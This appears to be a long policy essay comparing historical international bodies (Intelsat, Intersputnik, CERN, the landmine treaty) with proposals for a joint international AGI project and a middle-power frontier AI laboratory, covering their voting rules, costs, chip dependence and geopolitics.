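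### Why other states accepted

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that they lacked the technology. Their first communications satellite, the Franco-German Symphonie, was not launched until 1974, and it went up on an American rocket. Their own launcher, Ariane, first flew in 1979. If they had refused to join, they would have been customers of a system in which they had no say.

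Besides telephone service, members earned a return on the money they put in and could own the ground stations on their territory. Every member could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts for free in the system's equipment, though this did not extend to rockets. Contracts went to the best bid, but when bids were equal the manager had to try to spread the work among members roughly in line with their quotas. A government could leave on three months' notice, after paying what it owed.

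The Europeans also obtained a promise that the terms would be temporary. Under Article IX, the committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference to negotiate them. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger bargaining position later. American negotiators accepted this because the decisions they cared about most, above all the choice of geostationary satellites, would be made early.

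Wasserman (1979) argues in *Satellite communications* that the US government, the American carriers and the western European governments developed satellites just fast enough to discourage rival systems, and held back progress that would have damaged their other interests or given more countries a claim to share control. He calls this "pre-emptive underdevelopment". If he is right, Intelsat's early success as a monopoly came partly from holding back development that might have given users a wider range of services sooner.

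### The permanent agreements

The promised conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and ended in May 1971. According to a note to President Nixon's remarks published by The American Presidency Project, 73 of the 79 member states approved the text, none opposed it and four abstained. The new agreements took effect in February 1973, three years after the date set in the interim terms.

The permanent agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), created an Assembly in which every state had one vote, and which dealt with general policy, mostly through recommendations. The real power lay with a Board of Governors of about twenty to twenty-five people. Each governor's share of the votes still depended on how much the members they represented used the system, but no governor could now cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The board divided any excess equally among the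 other governors.

A substantive decision passed if at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it, or if no more than three governors failed to support it, however few votes the supporters had. The United States had 40 per cent of the votes, so the other governors could not reach two thirds without it. A nearly united board could still overrule it under the second rule, so it needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision. Under the interim agreement, it had been able to block anything by itself. To pass a decision under the first rule, it needed at least three other governors and another 27 per cent of the votes.

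Comsat managed the system under contract for six more years, and then an international staff under a director general took over. Members also gained more freedom to build separate satellites. They had to consult Intelsat first and, for international services, show that the satellites would not cause it serious economic harm. Intelsat's findings were only recommendations.

By 1979 the United States had given up much of its control over Intelsat, roughly when its negotiators had expected. Intelsat operated without American control for two decades. Regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, the end of the Cold War removed Washington's political reason for supporting it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

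### Intersputnik, the Soviet alternative

The Soviet Union turned down an invitation to join in 1964. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a memorandum that was secret at the time, recorded three Soviet objections. First, votes were allocated by use, and because most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, the Soviet Union would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes. Second, the Soviets saw the aim of a "single" global system as hostile to their own satellites. Third, Intelsat admitted only members of the International Telecommunication Union, which excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China.

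The Soviet Union proposed its own organisation in 1967. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the establishment of the "Intersputnik" international system* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1973), gave each member one vote, required a two-thirds majority of the board for decisions, and exempted any state that objected to a decision in writing. These rules were far more equal than Intelsat's, but the headquarters were in Moscow and only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. The CIA, which had reason to be critical, predicted that equality would prove "more apparent than real".

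The agency was also right that Intersputnik would not threaten Intelsat commercially. In May 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, while Intelsat had 83. Soviet satellites then flew in highly elliptical orbits that gave good coverage only of the northern hemisphere. The Soviet Union also agreed to build an Intelsat-type ground station for the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Intersputnik still exists and has 25 member states.

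A great power that expected to be permanently outvoted set up its own body, as China is now doing with its AI organisation in Shanghai. In the satellite case the split did little harm, because a second network added to the total cost but didn't make the first more dangerous.

### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments to consider Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant tasks. They think it is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial. They do not claim that a joint project would be a good idea.

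MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note with a draft treaty. He tentatively thinks such a project is desirable, but calls the note work in progress that he does not plan to pursue. The founders would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other founders would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out. China could join as an ordinary member.

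The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the system and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's approval to train their own frontier models. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Non-founding members could buy 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would belong to all countries "in good standing", with half divided equally and half by population. Owners would share profits in proportion to their stakes.

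To be in good standing, a country outside the project would have to refrain from cyberattacks on members and get permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. In return it would get paid access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty, and its share of the 10 per cent. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, a country with a hundredth of the world's population would receive about 0.08 per cent of the profits, which could still be a large sum if AGI did most of the world's work. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

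Votes would also depend on ownership shares. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any of them.

The United States might also be able to pass such a decision alone, depending on how the project counts votes. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent, but their shares would carry no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only states' shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two thirds. The only remaining check would be a rule that two thirds of the founders must also agree. MacAskill includes that rule in his outline but not in the draft treaty, so the draft would need to restore it.

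### When the product can be a weapon

Intelsat's members took little risk by accepting an American majority. If Comsat had abused it, they would have paid too much for calls or lost some contracts, and they still had their undersea cables. Armed forces also cared about satellite communication, but they built separate, classified systems. AGI would be much harder to divide into civilian and military systems, because a model that can do the work of an engineer or an analyst can do it for an army. In an interview for Forethought, Hadshar discussed whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. A state with that kind of advantage could ignore its partners' votes.

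MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the military uses of AGI matter more than those of satellites, and that the United States may be less willing to share AGI. Their main answer in Forethought's 2025 report is to limit membership. The Five Eyes states already trust one another with secrets, and other countries could join with less access. MacAskill and Hadshar also suggest that AI might help to check that nobody is using the shared models for war, and that governments may find sharing easier if defensive abilities arrive before offensive ones. They acknowledge that neither development is certain.

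A small membership deals with the danger of leaks, but the allies would still depend on American restraint. To reduce this dependence, MacAskill's note proposes putting half the project's computing power in other founding countries and giving the leaders of every founder a switch to shut down the data centres. "If technically feasible", each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished models, which would be usable only if two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would make an American seizure harder, but they are weakest for the half of the computers on American soil, where the government would control the buildings and could try to copy a model while it was running or disconnect the switches.

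The allies' best protection may be their control over parts of the AI supply chain. In the 1960s the United States needed other countries mainly for radio frequencies and ground stations. For AI it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and MacAskill imagines allies threatening to withhold equipment or sell it to China. He admits such threats look unlikely today but argues that governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close. That is plausible, although Taiwan would not be among the founders.

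The plan does less to ease the rivalry with China. Even if China bought all 23 per cent on offer, it would have about 24 per cent of the project, too little to block a major decision. That is far more than the Soviet Union's half of one per cent, but China would have to give up its own frontier models to get it, whereas the Soviet Union never had to give up its satellites. MacAskill recognises that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. He hopes the benefits of good standing would persuade China to hold back. If they did not, the project would be one side in the race, with more money and chips than before. He would welcome the larger lead, because a developer that is far ahead can slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

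American companies would also have to agree. Comsat began before AT&T had a satellite business to lose, and the government controlled every American rocket. AI companies, by contrast, already own nearly all the chips and sell AI products. MacAskill proposes offering them contracts, larger training runs and shares in the project, but they would have to stop developing frontier models independently.

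The timing of the renegotiation is a further weakness. Intelsat's early terms were tolerable because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and because votes were tied to use of the system, which was bound to grow abroad. The terms in MacAskill's draft are also interim, and it calls for permanent ones within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But the American 52 per cent would not fall as other countries used the system more, and AGI might widen the lead of whoever controlled it. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. In that case the allies would be weakest when the talks began, so they would need to settle the permanent terms before joining.

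## CERN and the proposals for a neutral AI laboratory

If the United States led an AI project on the Intelsat model, its allies would own part of the project but would otherwise depend on American restraint. Some researchers would prefer middle powers to build their own laboratory. They usually cite the precedent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Neither superpower was a member, and CERN grew into the leading laboratory in its field. However, it had American help from the start, which a frontier AI laboratory probably would not have.

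### A laboratory that Washington wanted

By the late 1940s, the accelerators physicists use to study the smallest particles cost more than any western European country wanted to spend alone. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949, according to a CERN timeline. The same year, Edoardo Amaldi's group in Rome worked out which accelerators it might build and what they would cost, as described in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, a letter in Physics Today.

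In June 1950 the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution at a conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, asking it to help set up regional laboratories. Rabi was a US delegate, and the State Department had authorised the resolution, according to Physics Today's *I. I. Rabi and the birth of CERN*. He offered no funding, and The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that UNESCO would give "an initial push" and leave the financing and operation to others. In *Cern's Early History Revisited*, Schopper (2005), a former head of CERN, argued that Rabi had essentially summed up earlier European efforts. That seems fair, but the resolution also showed European governments that Washington approved.

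The United States had good reasons to approve. A stronger western Europe suited its foreign policy, and American physicists would gain better-equipped colleagues. However, Rabi gave no official support to the Europeans who wanted to build a research reactor, which can produce plutonium. European governments also had a political motive. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) describes the laboratory as one of several schemes for bringing former enemies such as France and Germany together.

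Americans also helped with the technology. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven, a US laboratory on Long Island, showed visitors from CERN a new way to focus a beam of particles, which made a far more powerful machine possible for about the same money. CERN redesigned its main accelerator to use this method. The machine started up in November 1959 and was the most powerful in the world for some months.

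The Soviet Union did not join UNESCO until 1954 and took no part in founding CERN. In 1956 it and ten other communist states set up their own laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow.

### The rules that kept CERN neutral

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), put the organization's seat in Geneva, in permanently neutral Switzerland. It barred the laboratory from military work and required it to publish its results or make them generally available. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing a director requires the votes of two thirds of all members, and admitting a new state requires the votes of all of them.

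Members pay in proportion to national income. The original text, printed in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), capped each member's share at 25 per cent of the cost of the basic programme. The largest contributor could therefore pay a quarter of the cost and have a twelfth of the votes. Intelsat's founders would not have accepted such terms, because votes in Intelsat decided who got contracts and what calls cost. CERN's members were sharing knowledge that would be published anyway. They could also decline to fund extra projects, but then had no vote on them.

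CERN's treaty lets members withhold any information they think would harm their security if shared. This works because high-energy physics needs few such secrets. The founders left reactors and weapons to national governments, so CERN never had to decide who could be trusted with them.

### Two colliders

In the 1980s the United States planned the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator that would have restored its lead over CERN. It was to run through an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas. President Reagan's government approved it as a national project and then asked other countries to help pay. Few did, and Japan, the most important prospect, never committed. The expected cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel had been dug.

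CERN's members approved a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider, the following year. It would fit in a tunnel they already had. In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million in equipment and money, mostly for the detectors that record the collisions, and it became an observer without a vote. American physicists gained a large role in the experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012, at a small fraction of what the Texas machine would have cost.

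Foreign governments had little reason to pay for a machine whose purpose was American leadership. Many were already paying for CERN, where they had votes and a record of receiving what they had paid for. The United States built alone while it expected to win, and contributed to CERN only after Congress had abandoned its own machine. It is now winning in AI, with private money, so CERN's history gives little reason to expect it to back a rival laboratory.

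### The break with Russia

CERN kept working with Soviet physicists through the Cold War, even after the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, ended that tradition. In March 2022 the member states suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new joint projects. They later let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire, and the Russian one ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access. Russian citizens employed by institutes elsewhere could stay, and CERN kept its separate agreement with the international laboratory at Dubna, which annoyed Ukraine.

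The treaty's rules on votes, staff and publication did not change. CERN remains neutral in the sense that no great power controls it. But it is an organisation of European governments, and when nearly all of them took one side in a war, the laboratory did too. A similar AI institution meant to keep American and Chinese scientists working together through a crisis would probably face the same pressure. The damage from a break could also be greater, because researchers leaving a frontier AI laboratory would know how to build the next model, while physicists leaving CERN take home results that are already published.

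### The Oxford blueprint

People use "CERN for AI" for two quite different plans. One is to build frontier models, and the other is to set up a shared research centre where scientists from many countries study how to make AI safe. The research centre would need good computers but not necessarily the best models. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, suggested an AI body like CERN in 2023. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, thinks such a research centre would suit a group of like-minded, technically advanced countries better than the United Nations, because so few countries and companies have the necessary abilities.

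Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for the second in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Oxford University's AI governance initiative published in November. The paper has 29 authors, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They write for middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", and argue that these countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese models may have its data copied or its access cut, while one that avoids those models may fall behind in industry and defence. Abecassis and colleagues think a joint laboratory is the only affordable way to escape both.

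The economic argument for training a model jointly is sound but limited. Training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards, so ten countries can split the cost of one model instead of each paying for its own. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues do not say which countries would be members of their proposed laboratory. It would have a few core sites rather than one in each participating state, so that enough good researchers work together at each site. Governments could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Some countries could join as research partners with less access. Member governments would oversee appointed managers, who would be free to act quickly.

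The blueprint has no detailed timetable, though the laboratory could begin by renting computing power and later move to machines that members own. It would fund many small exploratory projects alongside a few very large training runs. The blueprint also says little about security beyond noting that members must protect trade secrets, consider national security when admitting partners, and avoid foreign-owned data centres where an outsider could tamper with a model or cut off service.

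Its central claim is that such a partnership "can feasibly produce frontier AI models". Most of the assumptions behind this claim have become less plausible in the year since publication.

### What the frontier costs now

Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, starting from about $480 million in 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 each year. By the same method, they projected that the cost of the leading cluster of chips would rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. They warned that the figures were unreliable and that several industry forecasts were much higher. Because a laboratory needs many experiments and several training runs, they concluded that the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars.

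That now looks too low by about a factor of ten. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) estimates that middle powers would have to spend roughly $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, wrote the essay in June 2026, after the US government cut off foreign access to a leading American model earlier that month. He says his numbers might be off by a lot but should have the right order of magnitude.

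| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost over four years (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other spending to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Taking over public supercomputers and renting others until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

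More than half the money would buy about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and somewhere to put them. A company's published cost for a final training run leaves out most of this, because researchers also need chips for experiments, later stages of training and the AI agents that write much of their code. Leicht notes that the American developer Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a single cluster, which suggests he is not exaggerating. The blueprint had forecast that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion to build.

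Europe's own plans are much smaller. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five "gigafactories", large public-private data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. Together they would have a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the European Commission did not invite bids until 30 July 2026 and that the first sites should open around mid-2028. The Commission now wants up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. At the Brookings exchange rate, the total is about $35 billion, or 7 per cent of what Leicht thinks a frontier laboratory needs. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

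Delay would also be costly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening one year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Leicht's project would need 5 to 6 gigawatts. If the loss grew in proportion, a year's delay would cost at least $25 billion, not counting competitors' progress in the meantime. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that waiting would cost about $100 billion every six months.

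The richest middle powers could still afford the laboratory. Together they could borrow $500 billion, and they spent comparable sums on the pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022. But the blueprint is wrong to present existing commitments as nearly enough to make the laboratory possible.

### Whose scientists, and whose chips

In the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. They took the names from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and included anyone born outside the two countries, even if they now work in California. The figure therefore measures how many people from the rest of the world a laboratory might try to attract, not how many would come. Cit
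ation counts also favour long careers, and a highly cited researcher may never have run a large training project.

Leicht thinks the laboratory would need about 150 senior researchers, paid $5 million to $8 million a year each, and some 3,000 other staff. Many would have to come from the leading American companies, whose staff know unpublished methods. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to get harder as those companies divide up their secrets internally. High pay may not be enough. Both he and the blueprint mention Meta, which has plenty of chips and offered enormous salaries, yet has struggled to keep up.

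The blueprint hardly considers a newer difficulty, which is that a new laboratory would need American AI agents to build its first model. Agents now do a good part of the work at frontier developers, the best ones are American, and either the companies or the US government could refuse to provide them. A laboratory that started with worse agents would progress more slowly and fall further behind.

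The laboratory's greatest dependence would be on chips. The blueprint acknowledges in its footnotes that access to sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-designed chips, and that its plans assume members can go on buying them. An American export rule could therefore stop the laboratory's growth, even if its headquarters, voting rules and staff were neutral.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against this. If Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold supplies that American chipmaking needs, above all the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia, which would lose a customer and its supplies, would then lobby for the sale. This might work, but only if the coalition stays united, and the United States would try to split it by offering individual members better terms. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and he thinks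 the likely core is the European Union, Canada and Australia.

Those absences would hurt. South Korea's would weaken the shield because the country makes much of the advanced memory that AI chips need. It also develops its own AI models, including eight notable ones in 2025, according to science ministry figures that Brookings cites.

### Is the frontier the right target?

Whether such a laboratory is worth $500 billion depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), sorts the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. This gives four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

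In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, and the US government restricts who may use them. A country without a frontier model is then in serious trouble, so a joint laboratory would be most valuable in this scenario. It would also be hardest to build, because American agencies would be guarding chips, models and staff most closely. If the gap is small, the laboratory is feasible but much less necessary, since members could use open models that are nearly as good. The best time to start would be before anyone knows which world is coming, but the case for spending the money is weakest then.

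Winter-Levy and his co-authors therefore favour measures that help in several scenarios, especially control over steps in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. This conflicts with Leicht's plan more than it first appears to. A government can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines to get either access to American models or chips for its own laboratory, but the same threat probably won't work twice.

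The Brookings paper proposes that middle powers pool only some layers of the technology. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, but build separate products. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care who operates the system and under which country's law. The starting point would be Noetra, a Japanese consortium of 44 investors that is developing models for robots. The paper acknowledges that Noetra will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and that this approach would not close the gap at the frontier.

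Brookings estimates that the more modest plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that available public instruments can supply only tens of billions. However, a grid, a data centre or a factory robot is useful even if the coalition never builds a leading model. Governments could also help by promising to buy the products. Public bodies in the European Union spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small share of that would exceed the gigafactory subsidies. The paper contrasts Airbus, which had its own capital and orders from airlines, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never had a product that anyone was responsible for.

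Abecassis and colleagues also say their proposed investment is not all-or-nothing, because a failed attempt would still leave trained people, data and computers. Leicht disagrees, arguing that second place protects no one if the United States restricts its best models, and that importing those models is cheaper than building a worse one if it doesn't. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Abecassis and colleagues concede that only frontier-level systems would remove the dependence they warn about. An attempt that fell short would be ordinary industrial policy, which may be worth having but would not need a new international institution or half a trillion dollars.

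Leicht predicts that "in the real world, none of this will happen." He prefers deals for access to American models, and Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, had already argued that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly recommends partnerships built on what each country does well. The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks that relying on American laboratories would only deepen Europe's capture by them (Caffarra 2026, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*). Replying to Leicht in *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj worries that such a high cost estimate for the laboratory becomes an argument for doing nothing.

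Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) is sceptical about middle-power cooperation in general. He wrote it just after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen that November. Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Supporters of a joint laboratory see the same dependence as a reason to cooperate. The record so far favours Rachman. In the year after the blueprint appeared, American spending rose far beyond its figures, the European data centres fell behind schedule, and Washington showed that it could and would cut off its allies. That last development is also the best argument yet for building the laboratory, but governments still have not committed the money.

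### More safety, or a third racer

The blueprint's title refers to development, and its stated aims are sovereignty, growth, competitiveness and national security. Abecassis and colleagues promise that the laboratory would strengthen its members' armed forces. They present safety as a goal of the research and as a way to recruit scientists who dislike how private companies work. They hope this recruitment would force other developers to behave better to keep their staff.

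A laboratory run by several governments could well be more careful than a company, because it would have no shareholders to satisfy and more people would have to approve a dangerous decision. But a laboratory that must catch up within a few years, before its funding and political support run out, would be under severe pressure to skip tests. Leicht's plan allows about two years from launch to a frontier model. Every month spent on extra safety checks would leave the laboratory further behind the systems it was meant to match.

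It is less clear how much the laboratory would speed up the race. Several American companies already compete with one another and with China, so a newcomer six months behind them would change their plans very little. One that caught up would have a larger effect. If the United States and China one day agreed to slow down together, they would also need the agreement of the laboratory, which would have many governments behind it and a large investment to recover. Its members could also use their position in those negotiations to press for restraint. Whether the laboratory helped or hindered an agreement would depend on its members' politics, since nothing in the blueprint's design determines this.

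A safety laboratory that did not try to build frontier models would avoid most of this. It could test models, study how they fail and develop methods for controlling them, at a small fraction of the cost. Its weakness would be that the companies that owned the most dangerous systems could decide what to show it, though it could still study open models. It would therefore need the great powers to cooperate, whereas the frontier laboratory needs them at least not to interfere. Middle powers that had gained this expertise could also serve as neutral inspectors under an agreement between the United States and China.

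### Publishing everything, or nothing

CERN's openness would not suit a frontier AI laboratory. The discovery of a new particle has no military use, but anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them and use the model, including to break into computers. The blueprint lets the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them, though it assumes licensing for illustration. It also predicts that the laboratory would rely on trade secrets, because AI developers protect their methods that way and seldom patent them.

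Such a laboratory would break the two CERN rules that made sharing easy, the ban on military work and the duty to publish. Its members would have to trust one another with secrets, and a government that fell out with the rest, as Russia did with CERN's members, would keep what its scientists had learned. Each additional member would also give spies another place to steal the models from. This is a reason to keep the membership small, although a smaller group would have less money and less claim to speak for the world.

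A laboratory could publish its methods for testing models and the failures it found without releasing the models. For some safety research, the decision to publish is harder. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer for well-meaning users, but also more useful to someone planning an attack. Such cases would arise occasionally at a laboratory that did only safety research, and in nearly all the work of one that built frontier models.

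### What a great power would gain

The United States got a share in good research from the Large Hadron Collider for a modest sum, without having to run it. A great power that backed a safety laboratory would get roughly the same. It might lend staff, sell computing time or allow tests of its companies' models. The main risk is leaks, which it could limit by deciding what to share. Because the laboratory would compete with nobody, this is the easiest kind of neutral AI institution for either great power to support.

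Backing a frontier laboratory is much less attractive to the country in the lead. The United States would be helping to create a competitor and giving up some control over who has dangerous models. It could ask for something in return, for example by selling the chips on condition that the laboratory kept its models as secure as American ones and tested them to an agreed standard. American officials would know more about such a project than about one built without their support, and the allies would have less reason to turn to China. But as long as American officials think the laboratory will fail without their help, they have little reason to offer this deal.

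Washington would lose little at first by tolerating the project. Nvidia wants more customers, and officials who expect the project to fail may see no point in angering allies over it. Leicht relies on this complacency. But the tolerance would probably end once the laboratory began to succeed, when most of the money had already been spent.

Washington could easily obstruct such a laboratory. It could refuse licences for chips, and Brookings expects that it could also tighten the conditions in cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use allies' need for military protection to discourage them from taking part. A gentler method is to offer members exclusive deals. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes great powers that tie middle powers into such deals, trading access to AI for resources or manufacturing. Some governments might welcome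 this. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents full alignment with one superpower as the most coherent path for many middle powers.

Obstruction can also backfire, as it did in the satellite business. When the United States launched the Franco-German Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, it insisted that their owners not compete commercially with Intelsat. The condition convinced European governments that they needed their own rocket, and within about a decade Ariane was taking launch contracts from American firms. A chip embargo on allies would give them a similar reason to develop their own chips, and perhaps to restrict the chipmaking machines that American companies depend on. But developing chips would take them much longer than building a rocket did, and the United States might judge that the AI race would be over by then.

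China's interests are more mixed. A third source of frontier models would weaken American control over the market, which would suit Beijing. But China also gains influence when other countries adopt its open models. Even without hostile intent, it makes the laboratory's position harder by offering models that are nearly as good and almost free, which draw away many potential paying customers. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, warned on interest.co.nz that both great powers could undermine any new institutions other countries tried to build. The United States could do this to the laboratory by withholding chips, and China by giving models away.

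## Treaties made without the great powers: landmines, the criminal court and the nuclear ban

Middle powers can also write rules, which costs far less than building a frontier laboratory. Since 1997, smaller states have led the creation of three treaties that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. One bans antipersonnel landmines, one set up the International Criminal Court, and one bans nuclear weapons. Russia has little frontier AI, but it is included here because it is a great military power.

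### How a ban is meant to reach states that refuse it

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but supporters of these treaties expect them to affect other states too, mainly through reputation. Once most governments have outlawed a weapon, a state that uses it has to explain itself, and its officers and diplomats may decide that the weapon is not worth the trouble.

Investors and suppliers may draw the same conclusion. A pension fund can refuse to hold shares in a company that makes a banned weapon, and a manufacturer may not want to risk a boycott over a small contract. During the campaign for the mine treaty, Human Rights Watch asked 47 American companies to stop supplying parts for mines, and 17 agreed, including Motorola.

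Alliances can add to the pressure on countries outside a treaty, because a member that is barred from helping anyone use a weapon will find it awkward to host an ally's stocks. The United States removed its landmines from Norway, Italy and Spain after those countries joined the mine treaty. Germany, Japan and Britain avoided this problem by deciding that American mines on their territory were not under their control.

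### The mine ban

In the mid-1990s the United Nations talks on mines required consensus, so any state that wanted to keep the weapon could block a ban. New limits agreed in May 1996 left many governments dissatisfied. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *land mines*, a small group of countries meeting in Geneva decided that only a total ban would be enough, and Canada offered to hold another conference that year. Fifty states came to Ottawa in October. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. He worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

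In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they cannot exempt themselves from any clause.

The United States asked to keep anti-personnel mines in Korea and in systems that mix them with anti-tank mines, to delay some duties for nine years, and to be able to withdraw during a war. The other negotiators refused because any exemption would have been open to every army with a difficult border, and President Clinton did not sign. Russia and China saw mines as a cheap defence for long land frontiers and preferred the UN talks, where they could block a ban.

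Members of the landmine treaty have largely kept their promises. By 2025, 94 of them had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, ICBL-CMC's annual report. Global Rift, drawing on the 2026 edition, counts 32 members that have cleared every known minefield. The number of states contaminated by mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

The effect on states outside the treaty is harder to establish. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the ban. Votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997, when 18 states abstained, to 173 in 2024, when 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. China usually votes in favour. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC now list twelve, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them.

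Global Rift argues that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines. That is true of the United States, which has hardly used them since 1991, but it is too generous to Russia, which laid them in Chechnya, and to India and Pakistan, which mined their border during a crisis in 2001 and 2002. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began its reports in 1999. American restraint is weak evidence of the treaty's influence, because the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Public disgust at mines probably explains both the restraint and the treaty. The export ban lasted until late 2024, when President Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to a policy he had announced two years earlier.

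Casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the mine ban treaty. Improvised mines were the deadliest type in 2024. Armed groups make most of these mines, and they cannot sign a treaty between states.

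The landmine treaty has no inspectors of its own to settle disputes between members. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines on their border, and after another blast the two countries fought for four days, until a ceasefire on 28 July. On 24 July Thailand used the treaty's procedure and asked Cambodia for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. Cambodia, which denied the charge, replied in October.

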